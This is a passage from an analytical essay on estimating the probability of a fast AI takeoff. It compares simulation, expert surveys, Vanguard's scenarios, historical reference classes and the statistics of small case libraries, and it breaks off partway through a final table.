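The weak point is that experts already know how each case turned out. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may judge DNA sequencing more similar to AI because they know it improved quickly. Asking for differences as well as similarities makes this harder to do unconsciously, but doesn't prevent it. Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on conflicts such as pay disputes, where experts can draw on many comparable cases.

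### Simulating the causes

A forecaster can estimate probabilities by simulation, which does not require a past case that resembles the whole takeoff. The forecaster builds a model of how the causes of progress, such as computing power and research, affect one another, and gives each uncertain quantity in it a range of values with probabilities. A computer draws a value for each of these quantities, calculates the resulting path, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

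For a small version that fits in a table, suppose that human researchers alone would need 2, 4 or 16 years to get from one milestone to the next, that AI speeds up their work by 5, 10 or 25 times, and that all nine combinations are equally likely.

| Years needed by humans alone | 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 1.9 months |
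| 16 | 38.4 months | 19.2 months | 7.7 months |

The step takes less than six months in five of the nine combinations, so the probability of a fast step is 56%. If all three speed-ups were 40% smaller, only three combinations would be that fast, and the probability would drop to 33%. The arithmetic doesn't show which set of speed-ups is right.

Davidson's 2023 model and the AI Futures Project's current model both take this approach to takeoff. Judgement can enter when modellers choose the inputs and again when they correct the results for what the model leaves out, as Lifland did in raising the project's probabilities of a fast takeoff.

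Simulation suits paths well because each run is a path. To weight the OECD's four scenarios, for example, one could assign each run to the scenario it most resembles and count the runs in each group, so that each scenario stands for a family of paths. Runs that resemble none of the four could go into a separate group, whose size would show how much the scenarios leave out. Unlike the distance formula, a simulation also lets one change a cause, such as a government's limit on computing power, and run everything again.

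The model may leave out an important cause or connect the causes wrongly, and more runs would then only make the wrong answer more precise. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models, vary their inputs openly and compare their predictions with events, as happens in climate modelling and economic forecasting.

### Asking a panel of experts

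The most direct method is to ask experts for probabilities, which can then be averaged. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing group of experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results.

In one question, experts gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

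The wording of the question makes these numbers harder to interpret as probabilities. The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A predicted share of votes equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. The expert would then predict a share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. An expert who thinks the probability is 23% and expects a unanimous panel would give the same answer.

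"Best match" also makes the outer scenarios open-ended. Superintelligence in 2029 would count as rapid progress, and so would progress that falls slightly short of the description. The three options therefore cover every possible future, unlike the OECD's four rules, but the 23% can't be used as the probability of a takeoff.

A later wave, in June 2026, included a question about when the rapid scenario would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it also included near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. Such forecasts for several dates would come close to a path, but they would leave out the correlation between years. If experts give even odds of a fast 2027 and of a fast 2028, their forecasts don't show whether they think a fast 2027 would make a fast 2028 more likely. As the worked calculation for the OECD's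 paths showed, that correlation can change which of two paths is more probable. To capture it, a panel would have to forecast whole paths, or forecast each year conditional on whether the previous one was fast or slow.

An average can also hide very different opinions. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On takeoff, experts disagree partly about causes. They interpret the same measurements differently, so METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the institute to find out where they differ most on whether automating AI research would speed up progress.

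The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Businesses need time to adopt a technology, which explains part of the gap, but different wordings of the same definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

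Most of the panel's forecasts imply much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies expect, and at least one now looks too slow. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

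### How an investment firm reached 10%, 60% and 30%

Forecasters can also combine these methods. *AI exuberance* (2025), the outlook for 2026 from the American investment company Vanguard, assigns probabilities to three AI scenarios for the next decade.

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly return on US shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy more than expected | 10% | 8% to 10% |
| AI raises US growth to a trend of 3% a year | 60% | 5% to 7% |
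| AI disappoints | 30% | −2% to 2% |

The outlook doesn't show how Vanguard calculated the three figures. For evidence, it refers to a statistical model of long-run trends and a comparison with past investment booms.

Davis, Khang and colleagues (2024), in *AI, demographics, and the U.S. economy*, estimated how 15 variables, including productivity, inflation, government deficits and population growth, had affected one another in the United States since 1890. They then simulated the years to 2040, with AI as the main unknown. They based its effect on productivity on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. In that pattern, productivity may dip at first, and the boost to growth peaks after seven or eight years and lasts more than 15. In their median forecast, AI's peak effect is well below that of electricity in the 1920s, a choice they call conservative.

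The simulations gave a 45–55% chance that AI would lift growth to about 3.1% a year, a 30–40% chance that it would fail to offset the costs of an ageing population, and a 10–20% chance that growth would stay near 2%. The 2025 list drops the last scenario and adds one in which AI exceeds expectations. The main scenario's probability therefore rose from about 50% to 60% partly because Vanguard divided up the possibilities differently.

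The other evidence is closer to an analogy. Vanguard compares spending on AI with the railway boom of the 1850s, the car industry after 1945, oil and gas from 1980 and telecommunications in the 1990s. Those booms peaked between 3 years 9 months and 5 years 6 months after they began. Vanguard dates the start of the AI boom to the third quarter of 2022, so it would peak between spring 2026 and early 2028 if it followed the same pattern. At the end of 2025, Vanguard judged AI investment to be at 30–40% of the past peaks and concluded that most of the boom was still to come.

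Saleheen and Ferreira (2026) confirm in *Economics and markets*, Vanguard's midyear update, that the forecast of 3% growth was based on this comparison. They now expect 3% growth as early as 2027, partly because AI investment has exceeded Vanguard's predictions, but they give no new probabilities for the three scenarios.

For Vanguard's purpose, rough probabilities may be good enough. At the middle of each range, the expected return on shares is 0.1 × 9% + 0.6 × 6% + 0.3 × 0%, or 4.5% a year. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the main scenario to the disappointing one lowers the expected return only to 3.9%, and the advice to hold more bonds would probably stay the same.

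None of this is much evidence about a takeoff. If AI's effect on growth must peak after seven or eight years, as the effects of earlier technologies did, the model can't produce a takeoff that lasts 18 months, however many times it is run. The 10% probability of a stronger transformation than expected can't be used as the probability of a takeoff either, because Vanguard describes that scenario by company earnings and share prices and doesn't state what AI would be able to do.

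## Which past episodes can be compared with AI

Vanguard's forecast assumes that AI will follow the pattern of electricity and computers. The economist Robin Hanson instead used the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, and concluded that the world economy might one day double every two weeks. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the choice of historical cases. People have compared AI with four kinds of episode: the improvement of a single technology, sudden jumps in performance, the spread of a technology through a whole economy, and changes in the growth rate of the economy itself.

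### Single technologies

Each of the OECD's four analogues follows one measure of one technology. Hobbs and colleagues use them to illustrate the shapes of their capability paths, but those shapes are less clear in the detailed records.

A forecaster could use aviation in the 1950s as a precedent for a stall or for an acceleration, depending on whether they looked at airliner speeds or record speeds. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 180 knots. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at around 500 knots, and most airliners still do. Concorde flew more than twice as fast from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines wanted to pay for faster planes. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt technological change, growth in the airspeed record jumped from about 16 to 129 mph a year in 1956, when airliners were approaching their present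 cruising speed.

Chips have a similar problem. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's largest chip of 2021 had 57 billion, an average of one doubling every two years. But clock speed, which used to rise with the number of transistors, has barely risen since the mid-2000s. Antibiotics fit the OECD's description better, since no major new class reached patients between 1962 and 2000.

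DNA sequencing is the OECD's example of acceleration. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001:

| Period | Cost per genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $95 million to $7 million | about 20 months |
| 2007–2011 | $7 million to $7,700 | about 5 months |
| 2011–2020 | $7,700 to about $700 | about 30 months |

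Nearly all the acceleration in sequencing happened in the four years when new machines replaced the old method. Progress afterwards was slower than before. Sequencing is therefore a good precedent for a burst of progress but a poor one for the OECD's rule that every doubling is quicker than the last. None of the OECD's four rules produces a path that goes from slow to fast and back to slow.

### Sudden jumps

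AI Impacts, a research group, studied how often technologies improve abruptly. For each trend, its researchers extended the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new data point came. Suppose a measure stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. It has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

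One study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found that 12 of them, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Ten events produced all of these jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a message. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit of weight.

AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound, not as the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. Its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) describes the cases as "heavily skewed" towards large ones. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that closer investigation would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which would reduce the share to 8%.

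Both percentages also cover the whole period for which someone studied each trend, often more than a century. For the next five years, the AI Impacts data can give very different answers:

- Each trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps per year on average, which implies a chance of 0.5% in five years.
- About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, so a trend with ten new data points in five years would have a chance of 13%.

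AI sets records often, so counting records instead of years changes the estimate by a factor of 26. Counting records seems more reasonable for a fast-moving field, but a hurried reader would be more likely to use the yearly rate.

Large jumps were also more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings or the size of ships. Of 16 such trends, 11 had a large jump, compared with none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. One possible reason is that a determined builder can push a single feature to an extreme and neglect everything else, as with the Eiffel Tower. General AI capability is more like how well a product does its job than like a single feature, so this is weak evidence against a sudden jump. The study also includes two trends from AI, and neither jumped by even ten years of progress. One is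 the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is the accuracy of image recognition when the program AlexNet transformed that field in 2012, but the trend before AlexNet consisted of only two years of competition results.

A takeoff doesn't have to involve a jump. The AI Futures Project writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its model has no discontinuities, only growth that becomes extremely fast. In *AI 2027*, weekly measurements of AI would show a steepening curve, though measurements taken only before and after the takeoff would show a large jump. A low rate of jumps is therefore not much evidence against a fast takeoff.

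### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if many industries adopt it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and all took decades to have much effect on productivity.

The light bulb dates from 1879. By 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright's *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* describes a pause of about three decades, during which US manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, this measure of productivity grew by more than 5% a year.

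David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The larger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the work. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so the benefits spread as new factories were built. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that many manufacturers did not electrify despite large gains for those that did, and points to finance and infrastructure as barriers.

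The length of the delay depends on when one starts counting:

| Technology | Possible starting dates | Period of strong effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1712 (Newcomen's engine) or 1769 (Watt's patent) | Britain, 1850–1870 | about 140 or 80 years |
| Electricity | 1879 (light bulb) or 1882 (Edison's first power stations) | US factories, 1919–1929 | about 40 years |
| Computers | 1951 (early commercial machines) or 1971 (microprocessor) | United States, 1995–2004 | about 45 or 25 years |

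The dates for steam follow the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimated that steam added at most 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. With the later starting dates, the delay shrinks from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and 25 for computers, and a forecaster might expect AI to need only 10 or 15. If computers are dated from 1951 instead, their delay is no shorter than electricity's.

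These delays measure how long a technology took to change the economy, not how fast the technology itself improved. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about ten times between 1971 and 1991, with hardly any visible effect on productivity statistics. AI could likewise go from automated coding to superintelligence while most offices were still learning to use the previous year's model. The history of general-purpose technologies is therefore reasonable evidence for forecasting AI's effect on output, but it provides little evidence about the speed of a takeoff measured by capability.

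In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) further divide inventions by how long their effect on growth lasts. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it led to other inventions and the microscope because it improved research itself. They consider AI's effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question. If AI is mainly a tool for research, past delays in reorganising factories are a poor guide to its effects.

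### The growth of the whole economy

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. The early figures come mostly from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. Hanson's preferred model has three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Date it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
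|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

The mode before hunting was the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. If a fourth economic mode arrives and is faster than industry by one of the factors in the table, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

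Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four modes together. It matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. But its next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years, and the long-run record does not distinguish between these possibilities. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which would be astonishing but slow enough for governments to observe and respond to.

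Some evidence already counts against the preferred model. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The model explained the gap between this and 6.3 years by a slow transition that would reach its midpoint in 2020, which implied that growth would speed up. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the world economy instead took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

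Roodman models the same history as one continuous acceleration. Without random shocks and depreciation, the model's growth rate is s × yᴮ, where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on output. With Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55 for B, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 32% less time. In the OECD's accelerating path, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes only 10% less time than the one before.

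If output doubles in 19 years and each later doubling takes 32% less time than the one before, the later doublings take 13 years, 8.9, 6.1 and so on. These add up to about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, fitted to data since 10,000 BC, gives a median date of 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that output may increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

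An earlier forecast shows how this method can fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By that date, the population growth rate had been falling for more than half a century.

Other economists doubt that technology has even grown exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. An annual gain of 2 is 2% when productivity is 100 but 1% when it is 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasts follow it too. But in Philippon's long-run data, the yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.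 Philippon measures productivity, while Hanson and Roodman measure total output, and much of the past acceleration in output came from population growth.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Forecasters who expect slow change usually compare AI with general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their reason is that AI methods, useful applications and adoption advance at different speeds. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities.

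The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence and then disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums, and found that most relied on statistical techniques several decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers needed experience on real roads, and safety concerns limited how quickly they could get it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

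The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users determine the speed of adoption, and hospitals buying prediction software are among the most cautious. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to buy anything. The project also argues that AI need not always learn from experience as slowly as it does now, since teenagers learn to drive in months. Its main point is that a takeoff needs very few adopters. AI companies are skilled users of AI, face little regulation of their research, and already use their own models to build new ones.

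This last reply is a good one if the question is how fast AI improves, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask when AI changes people's lives. They write that their argument for slow impact would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. Someone could accept a fast takeoff inside a few companies and still expect hospitals and building sites to change slowly, at least until AI became capable enough to remove the obstacles. The history of electric motors in factories therefore has a lot of bearing on a path measured in national income but little on one measured in time horizon.

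*AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects doesn't show that AI belongs with past technologies, because one would also expect gradual effects early in a takeoff. The objection is correct, but it only removes an argument for the slow class and gives no evidence for a faster one.

The two camps later described where they agree in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both consider AI a normal technology until it can do practically everything top humans can, including learning on the job. Both accept that such AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce it, because they think it would need long experience of the real world. So the disagreement over the reference class is largely about what AI will be able to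 do and when, and historical cases alone can't settle that.

Forecasters who expect radical change prefer to compare AI with the industrial revolution. They argue that judging whether growth can change speed requires cases in which it did, and that two centuries of steady growth in rich countries include no change on that scale. But the industrial revolution took more than a century, so even a close repeat would not produce a takeoff lasting months. In Hanson's preferred model, farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry worked alongside farming and took over gradually.

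Others compare AI with human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, yet humans build cities and spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued from this that modest improvements in a mind can bring enormous gains in ability. Paul Christiano replied in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or make technology, so their lack of it is unsurprising. AI companies, by contrast, try to improve their systems' useful abilities at every step, so usefulness should increase more smoothly. Christiano's point weakens the analogy considerably, but companies could still fail to notice an ability until some missing piece made it valuable.

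### The reference class problem

A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons can be classed with 50-year-old men, smokers or marathon runners, and his estimated chance of living to 80 depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but for AI the narrowest classes contain no completed cases, and the broader ones give different probabilities.

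Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects almost every theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the smoker has one probability of living to 80 given that he runs marathons and another given that he smokes, and neither is *the* probability. Likewise, "Given that AI develops as general-purpose technologies have, the chance of a fast takeoff is 2%" would be a meaningful claim, but a reader who rejects the condition would have no reason to accept the 2%.

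Choosing the class of past episodes most similar to AI requires saying in what respect they should be similar. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about similarity in general in 1972, using the example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may group bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Likewise, whether AI resembles electricity or the industrial revolution has no general answer. AI may be more like electricity in how businesses adopt it, and more like the population growth that followed farming in its possible effect on the supply of researchers.

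Whether experts rate similarity from 0 to 10 or a formula calculates it from measured features, a forecaster has to choose which features to compare. If the forecaster doesn't name them, readers have to guess. A sensible test for including a feature is whether it plausibly affects the outcome. The need to rebuild factories slowed the gains from electricity, so the need for expensive reorganisation is relevant to how fast AI raises productivity, but much less relevant to how fast an AI company can improve a model.

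Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, made a related complaint about the phrase "outside view" in a 2021 forum post. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used the idea to mean forecasting from similar past cases, such as predicting how long a project will take from how long earlier ones took. Kokotajlo found that people had also come to use the phrase for extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange, among other things. Evidence that counting similar cases improves forecasts doesn't support these other practices. Kokotajlo suggested that people drop the phrase and say exactly which method they used.

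Kokotajlo's advice applies to both sides. "New technologies always take decades" and "intelligence changed everything last time" are both loose analogies unless the speaker lists the cases and explains how they were chosen. Roodman's curve is more explicit, since anyone can check the data and the equation, but an explicit method can still use the wrong reference class. Roodman presents the result as a challenge to ordinary expectations, not a replacement for them.

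*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for large numbers of individual probabilities, but can't solve it for a single case. A hospital that predicts the survival of thousands of patients can find the groups for which its predictions are usually wrong and correct them. There is only one AI takeoff to predict, so forecasters have to defend their choice of reference class with an argument about causes.

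### When the technology does the research

The most important reason to doubt that ordinary technologies are a fair comparison is that AI may do the research that improves AI, in which case progress would speed up further progress. Technologies such as airliners and antibiotics can't do the research that leads to better versions of them.

Computer chips are a partial precedent for AI because each generation has helped to design the next. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Yet the number of transistors still doubled only about every two years. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up even that pace required 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, each doubling therefore needed roughly 14% more effort than the last, even with the help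 of better computers.

Such a loop speeds up if each doubling increases the research done per month by a larger factor, g, than it increases the research needed for the next doubling, f. Each doubling then takes f/g times as long as the one before. For chips, f was about 1.14, and companies kept the doubling time constant by hiring enough people to make g about 1.14 as well.

If AI does the research, its own progress could supply the increase. The same f of 1.14 can serve as an illustration. If each doubling of capability raises the amount of research by 27%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as on the OECD's accelerating path. If it raises research by only 5%, each doubling takes about 9% longer. Self-improvement therefore speeds up progress only if AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder.

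The share of the work that AI can do also matters. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit the speed. The AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's findings at Anthropic, which is what this formula gives if AI does about 41% of the work instantly. At that level, AI differs from computer-aided chip design in degree. It would differ in kind if research kept accelerating without more people, because the supply of human researchers has limited every earlier technology.

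Even then, other limits would remain, such as the time experiments take and the supply of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor stress such limits. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually. They also cite a study of 241 fields, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields where researchers publish more papers. So if AI produced huge numbers of papers, they might bring less progress than their volume suggests. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but sees no special reason to expect it of AI. In a passage that Asterisk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

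The world economy has had a loop like this before, in which more food supported more people, who had more ideas, including ideas for growing more food. Roodman draws on economic models that use this loop to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more researchers in the same way. If AI can do research, companies could again turn output into researchers by buying more computers.

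In this one respect, AI is closer to Hanson's and Roodman's cases than to electricity. But a child needs about twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of an AI in minutes if it has the chips. The historical loop therefore supports the claim that acceleration is possible, but gives little guidance on how fast it would be.

### Famous cases and hindsight

The best-known episodes are a biased sample of the past. Economists call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread widely, so every technology with that label eventually succeeded. In the 1950s, many people expected nuclear power to become as fundamental as electricity, but today it rarely appears on lists of general-purpose technologies. Anyone who compares AI with steam, electricity and computers is assuming that AI will matter about as much as they did and that only the timing is uncertain.

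A fairer class would include earlier AI booms and other technologies that looked equally promising at the same age. Funding for AI research fell in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after systems failed to meet expectations, and Hobbs and colleagues cite these "winters" in support of their stalling scenario. However, researchers in those booms had no products with hundreds of millions of users and much less evidence that more computing power would keep improving their systems. The winters therefore show that booms can end, but they are weak evidence about when this one will.

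Fame also favours the opposite conclusion, because a set of famous shocks contains too many jumps, whereas a set of famous successes contains too few stalls. People remember the atomic bomb and the telegraph because they changed so much so quickly. AI Impacts found its cases partly by asking for suggestions, and few people would suggest a technology that got 3% better every year.

The episodes are also defined in hindsight. Roodman observes that people hardly foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and named them only afterwards. On Roodman's graph of world output, one smooth curve fits well enough that both revolutions look like "gentle undulations". Hanson instead treats them as changes from one mode of growth to another. Any calculation of how often such episodes occur therefore depends on the model used to count them.

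Hanson tested how much later data mattered by fitting both models to data that ended in 1900. The simpler model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase and put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the new doubling time barely changed, so it predicted how fast the new mode would grow better than when it would arrive. This is a better test than fitting a curve to the whole record, but Hanson chose the form of both models in the 1990s, after the industrial economy had grown.

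Forecasters can reduce these biases by setting the rule for including cases before looking at their outcomes, and by describing each case as it appeared at the time. In 1900, for example, electricity was two decades old, lit 3% of American homes and had done little for productivity. A forecaster who compares AI in 2026 with electricity should use that description and record the boom of the 1920s separately, as an outcome.

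## What a small number of cases does to the probabilities

Forecasters will have only a handful of past episodes to compare with AI, even if they agree on which ones are relevant. To use the distance formula, they must estimate from this case library how much each value in a path usually varies and how strongly the values vary together. The library may be too small for that, and the resulting errors mostly affect the paths furthest from past experience, including fast takeoffs.

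### How many numbers the formula needs

For a path with p values, the covariance matrix C contains p variances and p(p − 1)/2 covariances, or p(p + 1)/2 numbers in all. One variable over three stages needs 6. The Covid-19 scenarios used two variables over three years, so they needed 21. Scoring the OECD's nine indicators over three stages would take 378. According to *Estimation of covariance matrices based on hierarchical inverse-Wishart priors* (2011), this growth makes the usual estimate unstable unless there are many more cases than values.

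Few technologies have records as long as the one Kritzman and colleagues used. They formed one three-year path for each year from 1929 to 2019, or 91 paths. But the path that ends in 1933 shares two of its three years with the path that ends in 1934, and a terrible year such as 1932 appears in three paths. Only about 30 of the paths share no years with one another.

### When no distance exists

Suppose a library contains two technologies, each with a two-stage path. The first had 2 doublings and then 3, and the second had 4 and then 5. The variance in each stage is 2, and so is the covariance between the stages. Inverting the covariance matrix C means dividing by its determinant, 2 × 2 − 2 × 2, which is zero, so C has no inverse and the formula gives no answer.

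This happens because the second technology was faster than the first by the same amount in both stages, so the library has no example of one stage speeding up relative to the other. The estimated variance in that direction is therefore zero, and even a slight departure from the anchor in that direction puts a path infinitely many standard deviations away.

Astronomers often have this problem because they estimate covariance matrices from a limited number of simulated skies. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) proves that the estimated covariance matrix C has no inverse unless there are more cases than values in each path. Nine indicators over three stages make 27 values, so a forecaster would need at least 28 technologies with complete records for all nine indicators.

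Software can hide the problem because many programs offer a "pseudo-inverse", which ignores every direction in which the cases don't vary. For example, a path with one more doubling than the anchor in the first stage and one fewer in the second then has a distance of zero from the anchor, so the formula treats it as an exact repeat of the recent past. A software setting can thus determine whether the same path is impossible or the most probable of all. Hartlap and colleagues strongly discourage using the pseudo-inverse in this situation.

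### Why unusual paths look too improbable

With a few more cases, C has an inverse, but the inverse is too large on average. Suppose the true variance is 1 and small samples give estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often. The estimates correctly average 1, but the formula divides by the variance, and 1/0.5 and 1/1.5 average 1.33 instead of 1. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains that underestimates of the variance inflate its inverse more than overestimates shrink it.

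If the n cases are independent and come from a normal distribution, the inverse is too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − p − 2):

| Independent cases | 3 values per path | 6 values per path | 27 values per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | no inverse | no inverse |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.5 | no inverse |
| 30 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 29 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

The distances grow by the same factor, and the exponential magnifies the error. A path with a true distance of 4 has a likelihood of 0.14. If having only six cases inflates the distance to 20, the likelihood drops to 0.00005, about 3,000 times lower. The average bias doesn't change the order of the paths, but it shifts probability from the distant ones to those near the anchor.

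The small number of cases has a modest effect on the probabilities of the Covid-19 scenarios. If the 91 overlapping paths are equivalent to about 30 separate ones, the distances are about 32% too large. Correcting them would raise the probability of a depression from 2% to about 3.5% and lower the probability of a U-shaped recession from 30% to 27%.

Astronomers often correct the bias by multiplying the inverse by (n − p − 2)/(n − 1), as Hartlap and colleagues recommended. This corrects the average, but any single estimate can still be badly wrong. With six cases, the estimated variance of one stage falls between 0.23 and 2.2 times the true variance in nine samples out of ten, and the sample doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. *Parameter inference with estimated covariance matrices* (Sellentin and Heavens, 2015) objects that the correction widens the distribution "in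 an essentially random way".

### The AI paths with fatter tails

Sellentin and Heavens instead average over all the true covariance matrices that could have produced the estimate, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Under some of those matrices, the spread is large and distant paths are fairly ordinary. The average is a version of Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. In a simulated test, the t distribution correctly predicted how often the true value would fall in each tail. The bias-corrected normal distribution did not. For example, the true value fell only 20% of the time in a region that should have contained it 30%.

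The likelihood under a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is (1 + d/ν) raised to the power −(ν + p)/2. *On combining estimated and analytic covariance matrices* (Heavens, Whiteway and Sellentin, 2026) describes a version in which ν is the number of cases minus the number of values. Six cases and three values give 3 degrees of freedom, so the likelihood is (1 + d/3)⁻³. The method also widens C, here by a factor of 5/3.

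The next table applies these alternatives to the four AI paths, with the spread s set to 1, as in the first column of the original calculation. The original calculation assumed that spread, but the table treats it as if it had come from six real cases.

| Path | Normal | Normal, bias corrected | t distribution | t distribution, C widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
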